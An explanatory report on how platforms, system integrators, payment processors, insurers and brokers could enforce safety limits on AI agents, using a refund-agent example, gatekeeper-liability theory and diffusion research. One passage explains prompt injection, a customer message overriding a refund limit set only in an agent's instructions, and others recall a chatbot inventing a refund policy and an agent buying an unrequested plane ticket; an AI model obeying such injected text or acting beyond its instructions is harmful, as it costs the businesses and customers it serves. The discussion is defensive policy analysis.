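# Intermediaries as control points for AI agents: insurers, brokers, platforms and system integrators

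## Who stands between an AI agent and its user?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal, plans how to reach it, and acts through software with little or no human approval of each step. Most agents run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model such as those OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train, and the same model may also power a chatbot. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) explains that a chatbot returns text and waits for the next prompt, while an agent calls other programs, queries databases and chooses its next action. For example, a chatbot asked to plan a holiday drafts an itinerary, but an agent can compare prices, work through the booking site and pay with a stored card.

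Researchers do not agree on exactly where chatbots end and agents begin. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 prominent products, includes only systems that work with little oversight, break a broad goal into steps, change something outside the conversation and cope with vague instructions. In practice this meant, among other things, at least three tool calls (uses of another program) without help.

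A developer is a firm that builds a foundation model, or builds an agent on top of one. A deployer is an organisation that uses the agent in its own business. Several other firms, called intermediaries, usually stand between the developer and the agent's end users, and the agent's use depends on their approval, service or insurance cover. Software platforms supply the tools that deployers use to configure and run agents. System integrators connect an agent to a client's data, software and working procedures. Insurers take on part of the losses that an agent may cause, and insurance brokers advise the buyers of that cover and place their risks with insurers. Payment firms move the money. One company can hold more than one of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains models and also sells a platform on which businesses build agents.

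Safety requirements for AI agents can work through a platform, an insurer or a payment network only if that firm is able to keep a deployer's agent within safe limits and wants to do so.

### How firms set an agent's autonomy

Autonomy is what an agent may do without a person's approval. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that it is a design decision, separate from what the agent is capable of. For example, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They sort agents into five levels according to whether the user acts as an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, notes that most agents are not fully autonomous, but agents on business platforms can come close to full autonomy. Staufer and colleagues found that people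 configure these agents by hand, setting each trigger and guardrail, and that the finished agents often run with no person involved, started by an event such as a new email.

A deployer adjusts an agent's autonomy mostly through four kinds of settings. Permissions determine which systems and data the agent can read or change. A spending limit caps the money it can move per transaction or per day. An approval threshold sets the point above which a person must approve an action before the agent takes it. Logging records what the agent did, so that someone can find a mistake and perhaps reverse it.

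A training exercise from Microsoft shows how such settings combine. An agent proposes a $350 exception to a shop's returns policy. The shop sends cases to a person if the agent's confidence score is below 0.75 or the amount is over $200. The agent's score is 0.91, but the request still goes to a person because of the amount. Applying the money limit regardless of confidence seems right, since a model can be confident and wrong.

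In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues warn that people who must approve many of an agent's decisions have little time to consider each one. For actions that can be undone afterwards, they recommend a ledger of the agent's actions as a lighter check.

People also loosen the settings as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, a coding agent that by default asks its user to approve each action. Newer users switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users had not simply stopped paying attention, since they also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Across a wider sample of customers' agents, a person seemed to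 be involved in 73% of tool calls, and fewer than 1% of actions appeared irreversible. These figures come from one company, which used its own model to classify the data. Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, so the pattern may be quite different for other work, such as handling a shop's refunds.

### A refund agent with a $500 limit

A mid-sized online retailer might want an agent to refund customers up to $500 without approval. The agent would read a customer's message, look up the order, check the returns policy and send the money back. Refunds above $500 would go to staff.

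The model's developer has shaped how the model behaves in general, but it knows nothing about this shop's returns policy and will probably never learn that the $500 limit exists. Anthropic reports that it cannot reliably tell which of a customer's requests belong to the same agent session. So someone further down the chain has to set the limit.

The first candidate is the platform. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, builds some safety layers into its agents that clients cannot configure, such as content filters and hidden safety prompts. The client decides which jobs to give the agent, how much it may improvise and when it must pass a case to a person. A platform can also determine how firmly a limit holds. On Fin, a customer-service platform whose agents can issue refunds through outside payment systems, the client can write threshold checks as fixed if/else rules,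 which the software executes exactly as written. A $500 limit written only in the agent's instructions is weaker, because a customer can send a message that overrides those instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. A platform can therefore permit refunds, limit them by requiring a check in code, or refuse them by not offering the function.

The retailer may also hire a system integrator, whose staff connect the agent to the order database and the payment account. In doing so, they decide many details that the retailer's managers may never look at. They might give the agent credentials that let it create refunds but not pay money into new bank accounts. They might decline to switch the agent on until it has run against last year's refund requests and the logs work. Or they might connect everything with an administrator's credentials because that is quicker. Staufer and colleagues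 describe this kind of agent as a joint product of the platform and the business that uses it, and neither can fully see what the other contributed. The integrator works between the two and may be the only outside firm that sees the whole refund procedure.

The money moves through a payment processor, the firm that handles card payments for merchants. Under the default rules in Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, a person must approve any refund, whatever the amount, that an agent starts with an agent-tagged key (a credential marked as belonging to an AI agent). Requests that nobody approves expire after 14 days. To let its agent issue refunds of up to $500 without approval, the retailer has to change the rule so that it applies only above that sum. By default, only an administrator can edit the rule, and Stripe logs the change.

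The number of refunds is also worth limiting. A thousand mistaken refunds of $499 would cost the retailer $499,000 without any of them reaching the threshold, and two partial refunds of $450 would return $900 on a single order. The retailer can add a condition that requires approval when too many refunds arrive within a set time, which guards against the first problem and partly against the second. Only one active rule can apply to each type of action, so the retailer must put both conditions in the same rule. It can also block agent refunds outright or delete the rule. Stripe could enforce a requirement but has chosen to offer a default instead. An agent using an ordinary, untagged key would not trigger that default.

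The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, sits behind the processor. It carries payment messages between the retailer's bank and the customer's bank and sets the rules that both banks accept as members. A network could permit agent transactions, require merchants to label them, or tell banks to stop serving merchants that break its rules. But the refund message it carries includes only basic details, such as the amount and the merchant, and doesn't show whether the customer returned the shoes.

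### The insurer and the two kinds of broker

The retailer will also want to know who pays if the agent goes wrong. Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had made up. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) lists this case among the typical failures of such systems. The paper is a long plan for insuring AI agents, led by a company with a business interest in the subject, but its glossary follows ordinary insurance usage.

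A premium is what the buyer pays for cover, in advance and usually by the year. Underwriting is the insurer's decision whether to accept a risk, at what price and on what conditions. An exclusion is a clause that removes a particular kind of loss from the policy. A reinsurer takes on part of an insurer's risk so that one very large loss, or many losses at once, does not ruin the insurer.

Insurance can also go wrong through moral hazard and adverse selection. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. For example, the retailer might raise the agent's limit from $500 to $2,000 because the insurer will pay for the errors. Insurers commonly respond with a deductible, an amount the buyer must pay before cover begins. Adverse selection occurs when an insurer cannot tell careful buyers from careless ones and charges both the same price. Careful retailers find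 the price too high and leave, so the insurer is left with careless ones, whose agents are more likely to issue refunds they shouldn't.

An insurer can cover the refund agent, exclude its losses, or cover it on conditions, such as requiring a person to approve every refund above $500 and the retailer to keep logs. Insurers' current requirements may differ. A payment processor can stop a refund by blocking it, but if an insurer declines the risk, the agent can keep working and the retailer bears the losses itself, unless a lender, a customer's contract or a law requires it to hold cover. A single mistaken refund of $499 would normally fall below the deductible, so the insurer is more concerned with a thousand such mistakes, or with a fault in a shared model that affects many retailers on the same day.

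The insurance broker works for the retailer. It explains what the existing policies cover, presents the AI agent to several insurers and negotiates the conditions. It cannot grant or refuse cover itself, but it can tell the retailer that no insurer is likely to accept an agent without logs. It can also decline to take the retailer as a client.

In research on how technologies spread, "broker" also means an adviser who introduces a technology to people who have not used it before, and who often adapts it to their circumstances. A consultant who has seen refund agents at three other shops and recommends one to this retailer is a broker in this sense, and system integrators often are too. This adviser influences whether the retailer adopts an agent at all and how much autonomy it gets at the start. The insurance broker usually gets involved later, when the policy is renewed.

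### Where to aim a rule

Shavit and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who tells an agent to buy the ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, and the firm running the agent could have required approval for purchases. The user could have made the purchases themselves, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent before selling the ticket. Each of them can blame the others, so a lawmaker who wants fewer such mistakes has to decide whom to make responsible.

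One possible control point is the developer. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose legal ceilings on how much agency developers may build into their systems, meaning roughly how independently and persistently a system pursues its goals. They also propose that insurers charge more for agents that score higher, although their measure of agency still needs testing. Another possible control point is the deployer. Guidance from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), presented in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, advises organisations to limit their agents' autonomy and access to data, and to define checkpoints that require human approval. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that the US Congress had passed no comprehensive law on AI agents by August 2026.

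The third option is the firms in between. The usual argument for it is that these firms are fewer than deployers and closer to use than developers, and both claims are reasonably sound. There are a great many deployers. In a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in mid-2025, cited by Staufer and colleagues, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Many deployers are also poorly prepared. Trout and colleagues cite a Deloitte survey in which only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. An inspector could not visit every deployer, but a large platform or processor that adopted a requirement would apply it to thousands of them with one change to its settings.

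The case for starting with intermediaries rather than developers has to rest on how close intermediaries are to the user, not on how few of them there are. Three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, by the estimate that Trout and colleagues use, so lawmakers should start with developers if only the number of companies mattered. A developer can make its model less prone to mistaken refunds in general, but it has no way to judge whether $500 is a sensible limit for a shop whose average order is $40.

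Some of these intermediaries are also closer to the agent's use than others. The processor can see the amount and the key, the insurer can see what the retailer wrote on its application, and the platform cannot foresee every way its clients will use an agent. Platforms currently tend to leave the decision to the client. Staufer and colleagues found guardrails that customers could set up, but no built-in containment, for 7 of the 13 business platforms in their index. All of these firms also earn their money from the deployers they would have to restrain, and the retailer that dislikes one processor's approval rule can look for another processor.

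## When can an intermediary enforce a safety requirement?

An accountant can stop a fraud by refusing to sign off a company's accounts, but the company pays the accountant's fees. Legal scholars studied such conflicts long before AI agents existed. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people responsible for a wrong that they might have prevented but neither committed nor chiefly profited from. In one version of this, which he called gatekeeper liability, the law penalises private parties who could have disrupted misconduct by withholding their cooperation. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are typical cases.

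### Kraakman's four conditions

A gatekeeper's main tool is refusal. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, compares it to an employer's threat to fire a reckless employee. His original article set four conditions for making a gatekeeper liable, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes in full. In plainer words, they are:

- The misconduct is serious, and the penalties that a state can realistically impose on wrongdoers do not deter it.
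- Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to step in.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whoever else they could turn to.
- Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Punishing the wrongdoer directly is simpler, so a lawmaker needs a reason to involve anyone else. One reason is that the wrongdoer may be unable to pay. A small retailer whose agent exposes its customers' card details might go bankrupt before compensating them all, and a larger fine would not make it more careful. Huang, in a University of Chicago dissertation, adds that governments therefore have to catch more wrongdoers instead of just raising fines, and that catching them is expensive. A bank or an auditor already sees its client's affairs and can often spot trouble earlier and more cheaply than the government can. However,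 *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that gatekeeper liability makes sense only if adding it to direct liability deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives do, and that this is very hard to show.

The condition about incentives is meant to prevent unnecessary law. An auditor with a good reputation can charge higher fees because investors trust its clients, so it has a reason to turn fraudsters away even without a legal duty to do so. Scholars disagree about how strong such incentives are. US courts and legislatures speculated that online platforms had enough market incentive to police bad actors voluntarily, but Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that this view relies on outdated economics. Their doubt seems to apply to AI agents too, because a platform that charges by use earns as much from a careless client as from a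 careful one, at least until something goes wrong.

Reliability matters because one strict gatekeeper achieves little if a lenient one will take the same client. In a later summary, Kraakman writes that success depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can find another intermediary, especially when the misconduct is intentional. Most unsafe AI agents probably result from carelessness, which makes the problem somewhat easier. A fraudster turned away by one bank will try another, but a retailer whose agent gives refunds too freely will probably set a daily cap if its payment processor insists on one, rather than move its whole business. That could change if the requirement cost the retailer more than moving would.

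The last condition is about detection, and a badly designed rule can discourage gatekeepers from looking for violations. Zittrain describes two American defamation cases involving online services. In 1991 a court treated CompuServe as a passive distributor and excused it from liability for a newsletter it carried. In 1995 another court held Prodigy to the stricter standard of a publisher because it screened its message boards. The court acknowledged that Prodigy might want to become more passive to avoid liability, and Congress overrode the ruling the following year. A platform that was liable only for the unsafe agents it knew about would have a similar reason not to read its clients' logs. Kraakman discusses a related problem with employers, who may avoid monitoring their staff if what they find can be used against them. One solution is to make firms liable for failing to take reasonable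 steps to monitor.

### Regulators, intermediaries and targets

Kraakman's gatekeepers mostly decide whether to serve a client, but many intermediaries do more. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017), in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, describe regulation as a relationship between a regulator that makes a rule, a target that has to follow it, and an intermediary between them. The intermediary may explain the rule, help the target comply, check whether it has, and tell the regulator which parts of the rule don't work. Regulators use intermediaries to supply what they lack, such as expertise, independence or enough inspectors. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, supplements its limited number of inspectors with private auditors who monitor food imports.

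The regulator does not have to be a government. Fairtrade International writes its own standards and contracts with a separate organisation to audit producers. For the refund agent, a government might require a spending limit on any agent that moves money, and payment processors might check that each retailer had set one. If a card network wrote the requirement instead, the network would be the regulator and the retailer's bank the intermediary. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which applies this theory to AI, also defines an intermediary as someone who acts in conjunction with a regulator. A processor that sets its own default limit when no rule requires one is therefore not a regulatory intermediary in this sense, and it can drop the limit at any time.

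Abbott and colleagues use "capture" to mean that one of these parties dominates another. The familiar case is an industry that controls its regulator, but intermediaries create other possibilities. A target can capture an intermediary, for example, because it often pays the intermediary and can choose a lenient one. In 2012 a fire struck a factory in Karachi that accredited private auditors had recently certified. Huang cites a similar diagnosis of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting scandal. Its auditors were close enough to the company to monitor it, but they were selling it other services and didn't want to lose the client.

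Intermediaries can also shape the rules to suit themselves. Auditors and standards bodies may press for regulation that increases demand for their services. Checking documents costs inspection firms less than visiting sites, so they prefer it and favour requirements that a client can meet on paper. A firm that certified AI agents might likewise prefer checking that a retailer has a written refund policy to running a thousand test refunds, even though it would learn much more about the agent from the tests. Regulators, too, may bring in an intermediary mainly to appear to be doing something.

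### Five questions about any intermediary

For AI agents, these ideas can be condensed into a short test:

1. Does most use of agents pass through this firm?
2. Can the firm see the risk?
3. Can it refuse, or set conditions?
4. Does it gain from refusing?
5. Can users go round it?

A chokepoint is an intermediary that most deployments must go through and that can refuse them or set conditions. A bypass is any way to deploy an agent without going through that intermediary. For example, *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses rules for the companies that supply computing power for AI. It concludes that governing through intermediaries is necessary but not sufficient, partly because such rules would miss open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on other machines.

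A firm may gain from refusing unsafe clients because they cost it money, or because a law penalises it for approving them. Under Kraakman's condition about missing incentives, such a law is needed when firms lack their own incentive to refuse. The test omits his requirement that direct penalties must have failed, because that concerns whether to involve intermediaries at all.

A simple calculation shows why an intermediary has to do well on every question. Suppose that 70% of deployments pass through a platform, that the platform detects 60% of the unsafe ones it handles, and that it refuses half of those it detects. These figures are made up. Of every 100 unsafe deployments, 70 reach the platform, which detects 42 and refuses 21:

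0.70 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.21

The platform therefore stops 21% of unsafe deployments, although none of the three figures looks especially low. Even if every deployment had to pass through it, it would stop only 30%. Improving the lowest figure usually helps most. Raising the refusal rate from 50% to 60% increases the result to about 25%, while raising the platform's share of deployments from 70% to 80% increases it to 24%. In this example, a lawmaker would do slightly better by getting the platform to refuse more often than by sending more deployers through it.

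The 21% also assumes that no refused deployer switches to another platform. If a third of them took the same agent to a platform that accepted it, the figure would fall to 14%. Another assumption is that careless deployers are as likely as careful ones to use this platform. If careless deployers preferred platforms with fewer checks, and only half of the unsafe deployments came to this one, the figure would be 15% even if nobody switched after a refusal.

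A second intermediary can help. If an insurer had the same figures as the platform and its refusals were statistically independent of the platform's, together they would stop about 38% of unsafe deployments. But they may well miss the same problems. For example, if both rely on the retailer's description of its agent, both will miss whatever the retailer leaves out.

### Iranian oil tankers in 2012

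In 2012, the European Union used insurers as an effective chokepoint on Iran's oil trade. Tankers carry liability insurance against oil spills and injuries, mostly from mutual insurers called protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs. From 1 July, as part of its sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme, the EU banned European insurers from covering ships that carried Iranian oil.

Few shipowners could avoid these insurers, which covered about 95% of the world's tankers, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. Post's *Japan's P&I club cuts cover for ships in Iran* reports that even the Japanese club, which did not fall directly under the EU rule, could offer only a fraction of its usual cover because it depended on European reinsurance.

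The insurers had a simple risk to detect, since they only needed to know where the oil came from. Refusing cover was also powerful because the cover was compulsory. Forbes' *Is Iran Resorting To An Insurance Scam To Keep Oil Exports Going?* (2012) notes that maritime authorities require the largest tankers to carry third-party liability insurance, and that most ports would turn away a ship without it. Unlike a retailer whose refund agent no insurer will cover, the owner of an uninsured tanker could not just accept the risk and carry on.

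The insurers had no commercial reason to refuse cover for ships carrying Iranian oil, but the law required them to. West P&I's *Iran Sanctions*, a notice to shipowners, explained that carrying the oil would trigger an exclusion even where the voyage remained legal. It recommended that owners who wanted to continue find another insurer or a state guarantee.

Many owners stopped carrying Iranian oil instead. PortNews' *EU's Iran sanctions to curb cover on crude oil ships* reports that companies controlling more than 100 supertankers announced in February, months before the ban began, that they would stop. In July, Japan's imports from Iran were 52.5% lower than a year earlier and South Korea's were 42% lower, according to Insurance Journal (2012). Iran's total exports fell from 2.6 million barrels a day in 2011 to just below 1.3 million by 2013, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration.

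Insurance explains only part of that fall. The EU also stopped buying Iranian oil, and the nearly 600,000 barrels a day it bought in 2011 equal a little under half of the lost exports. Oil & Gas Journal's *Iran's oil exports* notes that Asian buyers had another reason to cut back, since the United States had exempted them from financial sanctions in return for buying less. It still judges that the insurance ban had a significant effect on sales outside Europe.

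The buyers also found ways round the ban within weeks. China and South Korea asked Iran to deliver the oil in its own tankers, which made Iran responsible for the insurance. Japan's government offered guarantees of up to $7.6 billion, and India allowed state insurers to provide up to $50 million of cover per owner, far less than the usual $1 billion. In late August, Insurance Journal reported that Asian imports would return to their pre-ban level in September. Because insurance was compulsory, buyers needed a government's help to get round the ban, but several governments were willing to provide it.

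### Why blocking trade did not make it safer

The EU's insurance ban was meant to reduce Iran's oil sales, not to make tankers safer. It helped to reduce sales, but it may have made the ships that kept sailing less safe. *Iran Oil Liability Fears Grow as Insurance Ban Bites* (Saul and Neligan, 2012) found that most of these ships had turned to state-backed schemes or to Kish, a new Iranian insurer. Kish promised cover of up to $1 billion, but sanctions on banks made it doubtful that it could pay claims abroad. The leading classification societies, which check that ships meet safety standards, had also left Iran under pressure from sanctions. One shipping executive warned that the risk of an accident rises whenever such technical support is withdrawn. These were fears about accidents, not reports of actual spills.

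Shipowners also could not get insurance under the ban by fitting better equipment or training the crew, because the insurer had to refuse them over their cargo. An intermediary that wants safer behaviour has to know which precautions work, approve clients that take them, and check later that they are still in place. The risk of refusal then gives clients a reason to take those precautions.

Kraakman's article distinguishes several roles that help explain the difference. In Zittrain's summary, a bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, while a chaperone has a long relationship with a client and can monitor and influence what it does. A whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing to the authorities. The tanker insurers were bouncers. A payment processor that blocked every refund from an agent-tagged key would also be a bouncer, and the retailer might respond by giving its agent an ordinary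 key, which would remove even the default approval step. A chaperone might instead make the retailer test the agent on old refund requests, cap its daily total and keep logs. The chaperone would need to know much more about the retailer's business, and someone would have to pay for the work.

The 21% calculated earlier ignores this difference because it counts every refusal as a success. A refused retailer may give up on the agent, fix it, or take it elsewhere unchanged. The retailer ends up using a safer agent only if it fixes the one it has, and it can do that only if the intermediary has explained what was wrong.

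## What does diffusion research say about who controls adoption?

An intermediary can make an agent safer only if it influences whether a business adopts the agent or how the business sets it up. Diffusion researchers have studied this kind of influence for more than eighty years. Rogers (2003), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, the field's best-known textbook, defines diffusion as the process in which people communicate an innovation over time among the members of a social system, such as a village or a profession. The share of members who have adopted the innovation usually follows an S-shaped curve. Among 259 Iowa farmers, for example, only 10% had adopted hybrid seed corn after five years, but 40% had three years later, and all but two had by 1941.

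### Change agents and the power to decide

Rogers uses the term "change agent" for a person who tries to influence clients' decisions about an innovation on behalf of an outside organisation. Change agents usually promote new ideas, but they may try to slow the adoption of those they consider harmful. A consultant who recommends an AI agent that handles refunds to a retailer, or advises it to wait a year, fits this description.

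Change agents, who try to persuade people to adopt an innovation, often fail. In Los Molinas, a Peruvian village of 200 families, a health worker called Nelida spent two years urging households to boil their drinking water, but she had no power to require it. She visited 21 families between 15 and 25 times each and persuaded 11 of them. By local custom, only sick people drank boiled water. Nelida also concentrated on women whom the others did not imitate, including one known for her poor health and one outsider. Rogers thinks she should have approached the village's opinion leaders, the people whose advice others already followed.

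Rogers also writes about gatekeeping, meaning control over the flow of messages through a channel. A trade magazine editor who decides which AI agents to review is a gatekeeper in this sense. Kraakman's gatekeepers withhold a service the client needs, which is a stronger form of control.

Adoption also depends on who makes the decision. In Rogers' terms, an individual who chooses independently makes an optional decision, and a group that chooses by consensus makes a collective one. In an authority decision, a few people with power, status or expertise choose for everyone else. A contingent decision can be made only after an earlier one. For example, a retailer can let its agent refund $500 without approval only if its payment processor has already decided to allow it.

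Innovations generally spread fastest when people in authority decide whether everyone adopts them, though this depends on how willing those people are. In 1601 an English captain, James Lancaster, gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of his four ships, and they stayed healthy. On the other three, 110 of 278 men had died of scurvy by the middle of the voyage. The British Navy did not adopt citrus juice until 1795, and merchant ships followed in 1865. An intermediary that sets conditions for thousands of businesses could similarly delay a useful precaution in all of them at once.

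People may also get round an authority's decision or force the authority to reverse it. A 1966 US law required seat belts in new cars, but drivers could ignore them. In 1974 another law required a device that stopped the car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Drivers disliked it so much that Congress reversed the requirement after about a year. If a payment processor insisted on human approval for every agent refund, its clients might react similarly, and they could move to a competitor without needing a change in the law.

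### Firms that learn on behalf of others

A business may know about a useful technology but not know how to run it. Attewell (1992), in *Technology Diffusion and Organizational Learning*, used surveys and ethnographic research to study how computing spread through American business, and argued that this lack of know-how held back adoption. New kinds of firm then reduced the know-how a business needed. Service bureaus, for example, ran jobs such as payroll on their own computers, so clients didn't have to buy a machine or hire programmers. Consultants supplied expertise, and the technology itself became simpler. Adoption sped up as a result, and firms that had first bought computing as a service later brought it in-house.

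If AI agents follow the same path, the intermediaries that sell know-how will be most influential early on. A safety rule that relied on system integrators might cover many deployments at first, then fewer each year as businesses learned to connect agents themselves. A payment processor should keep its influence longer, because even a retailer that understands agents well still needs someone to process its payments.

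Intermediaries can do more than supply know-how. Howells (2006), in *Intermediation and the role of intermediaries in innovation*, reviewed earlier research, built a typology of intermediaries' functions and applied it to British cases. He defines an intermediary as any organisation that acts as an agent or broker between two or more parties in some part of the innovation process. It might find a firm a partner, broker a deal, mediate between organisations that already work together, or help to find advice and funding. The typology also includes testing and accreditation, so one intermediary may both promote a technology and check it. An integrator that is paid when an AI agent goes live has a reason to keep its testing brief.

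The businesses that depend most on this help are probably the least able to judge it. *Innovation intermediaries for regional innovation* (2025), a policy brief, distinguishes intermediaries that suit firms at the technological frontier from those better at helping firms further behind adopt existing technology. A mid-sized retailer buying its first refund agent would usually want the second kind, and may have nobody on staff who can tell whether the integrator tested the agent properly.

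### Did doctors copy their colleagues or listen to salesmen?

The drug company Lederle launched the antibiotic tetracycline in November 1953, and the drug's spread became a standard test of whether people adopt innovations because their peers have. For *Medical Innovation* (1966), Coleman, Katz and Menzel surveyed 228 doctors in four small Illinois cities. Each doctor named up to three colleagues they discussed medical practice with and up to three they went to for advice. The researchers also searched prescription records for the date when each of 125 general practitioners first prescribed the drug. Later scholars often cited the book as evidence of social contagion, in which exposure to other people's knowledge, attitudes or behaviour makes a person more likely to adopt.

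Lederle was also advertising heavily at the time. Its first-year budget allowed 105 mailings to every physician in the United States, and its sales representatives visited doctors. Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, pointed out that earlier analyses had left this marketing out. If advertising and the number of adopters rise together, an analyst who looks only at the adopters may credit colleagues with an effect that the advertising produced. Van den Bulte and Lilien quote Max Weber's example of people in a street who all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain, without copying one another.

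To separate the two influences, Van den Bulte and Lilien counted the pages of tetracycline advertising in three medical publications. Since doctors may remember an advertisement for months, they treated advertising as a stock that loses a quarter of its value each month:

M(t) = m(t) + 0.75 × M(t − 1)

Here m(t) is the advertising in month t and M(t) is the accumulated stock. A hundred pages in January would count as 75 in February and about 56 in March. They then estimated how likely each of 121 doctors was to start prescribing tetracycline in each of 17 months, taking account of the doctor's age, journal subscriptions and other characteristics. They used four measures of exposure to colleagues who had already adopted.

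Without the advertising data, contagion appeared under all four measures. The odds of adoption were two to three times as high for a doctor with the maximum exposure as for a doctor with none. When the analysis included advertising, none of the four effects was statistically significant. Lederle's advertising predicted adoption in every version of the analysis, though only weakly in one.

This undermines the old evidence for contagion, but it does not prove that colleagues had no influence. The advertising figures varied from month to month but were the same for every doctor, so their apparent effect could have come from anything else that grew over the same period. Van den Bulte and Lilien had no records of sales visits, and they acknowledge that their model does not separate hearing about a drug from deciding that it is good, so it might miss a moderate influence from colleagues on that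 decision. Doctors' own accounts suggest this is possible. Asked where they had first learned of the drug, 52% named a sales representative and 10% a colleague. Asked for their last source before adopting it, 28% named a colleague and only 5% a representative.

Other research also attributes less influence to colleagues than the original study did. *Social Contagion and Innovation* (Burt, 1987) had already concluded from the same data that contagion was not the dominant factor. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, a later study of doctors in Manhattan, found that both marketing and contagion affected adoption. It estimated the social multiplier of marketing, the additional effect from doctors influencing one another, at about 11%.

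A similar mistake would be easy to make with AI agents. If fifty retailers switch on refund agents in the same quarter, they may be copying each other, or the same platform's sales team may have called on all of them. In the second case, a lawmaker who wanted retailers to start with tighter limits on their agents should first address what the platform sells and recommends.

The tetracycline researchers recorded when a doctor first prescribed the drug but not whether the patient needed it, so fast adoption in their data does not imply good use. Van den Bulte and Lilien cite a study of 88 general practitioners in North Carolina from the same decade. Two-thirds of them gave antibiotics to every patient with a respiratory infection without trying to find out whether it was viral or bacterial, although antibiotics do nothing against viruses. A sales campaign could get such doctors to adopt a drug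 with fewer side effects without making them any more careful about when to prescribe it.

### Help with electronic health records

Public agencies can also create intermediaries to speed adoption. In 2009 most American doctors still used pen and paper for medical records, according to *Regional Extension Centers*, an announcement from the federal office for health information technology (ONC). A law passed that year offered doctors payments for "meaningful use" of electronic records, which meant using the software in ways that met federal criteria. ONC also set up 62 regional extension centres to help small, rural and underserved practices at each stage from choosing a system to qualifying for the payments.

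Lynch, Kendall and colleagues report in *The Health IT Regional Extension Center Program* that the centres had recruited almost 134,000 primary care providers by June 2013, or 44% of the country's total. Of these, 86% were using a record system with advanced functions and 48%, or about 64,000, had demonstrated meaningful use. The programme's goal for meaningful use was more than 100,000 providers. Getting practices to install the software was evidently easier than getting them to use it as the criteria required.

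ONC then paid for an independent evaluation, which AIR's *Health Information Technology Regional Extension Center Evaluation* describes. Becker's Hospital Review reported that 68% of participants received payments for the first stage of meaningful use, compared with 12% of nonparticipants. Healthcare Innovation's *ONC’s Regional Extension Centers Program Boosted EHR Adoption* (2016) presented the findings as showing that the programme had a significant impact.

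The centres probably helped, but the comparison cannot show by how much. Practices chose whether to take part, and those that already wanted the payments had the most reason to sign up. The payments were also a strong incentive by themselves. By 2014 about three-quarters of doctors reported using certified electronic records, including many who had never worked with a centre.

The payments came closer to a safety requirement than the advice did. The first-stage criteria included switching on automatic checks for dangerous drug interactions, so doctors who qualified had adopted a precaution as well as a product. But the 68% figure only shows how many doctors received payments. Doctors can ignore the warnings, so an evaluator would also have to compare prescribing errors to learn whether the checks protected patients.

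### How much can an intermediary slow adoption?

In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass put both of the influences in the tetracycline dispute into one equation. Let F be the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted. The rate of adoption among those who have not is:

adoption rate = p + qF

The number p stands for influences from outside the group, such as advertising or a consultant's advice, and q for the influence of earlier adopters. Take p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 per year, which are close to the averages in older applications of the model. At the start, when F is zero, the remaining firms adopt at a rate of 3% a year. Once half have adopted, the rate is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5, or 22% a year. The number of new adopters is highest at:

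time of peak = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

With these values, the peak comes after about 6.2 years. If intermediaries halve p, perhaps because integrators advise clients to wait, the peak comes after about 8.2 years. Intermediaries might instead halve q, for example by refusing to let a client copy another client's set-up until they have reviewed it.

| | p = 0.03, q = 0.38 | p halved | q halved |
|---|---|---|---|
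| Peak of new adoption | 6.2 years | 8.2 years | 8.4 years |
| Adopted after 5 years | 33% | 19% | 21% |
| Adopted after 10 years | 81% | 66% | 52% |
| Adopted after 15 years | 97% | 93% | 78% |

Halving p delays the start of adoption, but earlier adopters then draw in the rest, and after 15 years the difference has almost disappeared. Halving q has a more lasting effect because it weakens earlier adopters' influence on the rest.

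The model keeps p, q and the number of eventual adopters fixed, and it omits firms that abandon the technology or go to another supplier after a refusal. It also cannot prove that adopters imitate each other. Van den Bulte and Lilien note that a steadily falling price can produce an S-shaped curve if buyers differ in what they will pay, even when no buyer influences another.

For AI agents, the most serious omission from the adoption curve is autonomy. A retailer whose agent drafts refunds for staff to approve and a retailer whose agent pays out $500 at a time on its own each count as one adopter. If an intermediary persuaded every client to use the safer arrangement, with staff approval, the curve would not change.

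If we assume that every adopted agent causes the same amount of harm each year, a rough calculation suggests that halving p would reduce total harm by 42% in year 5, but by only 19% in year 10 and 4% in year 15. Halving the harm per agent, without delaying adoption, would reduce total harm by 50% in every year.

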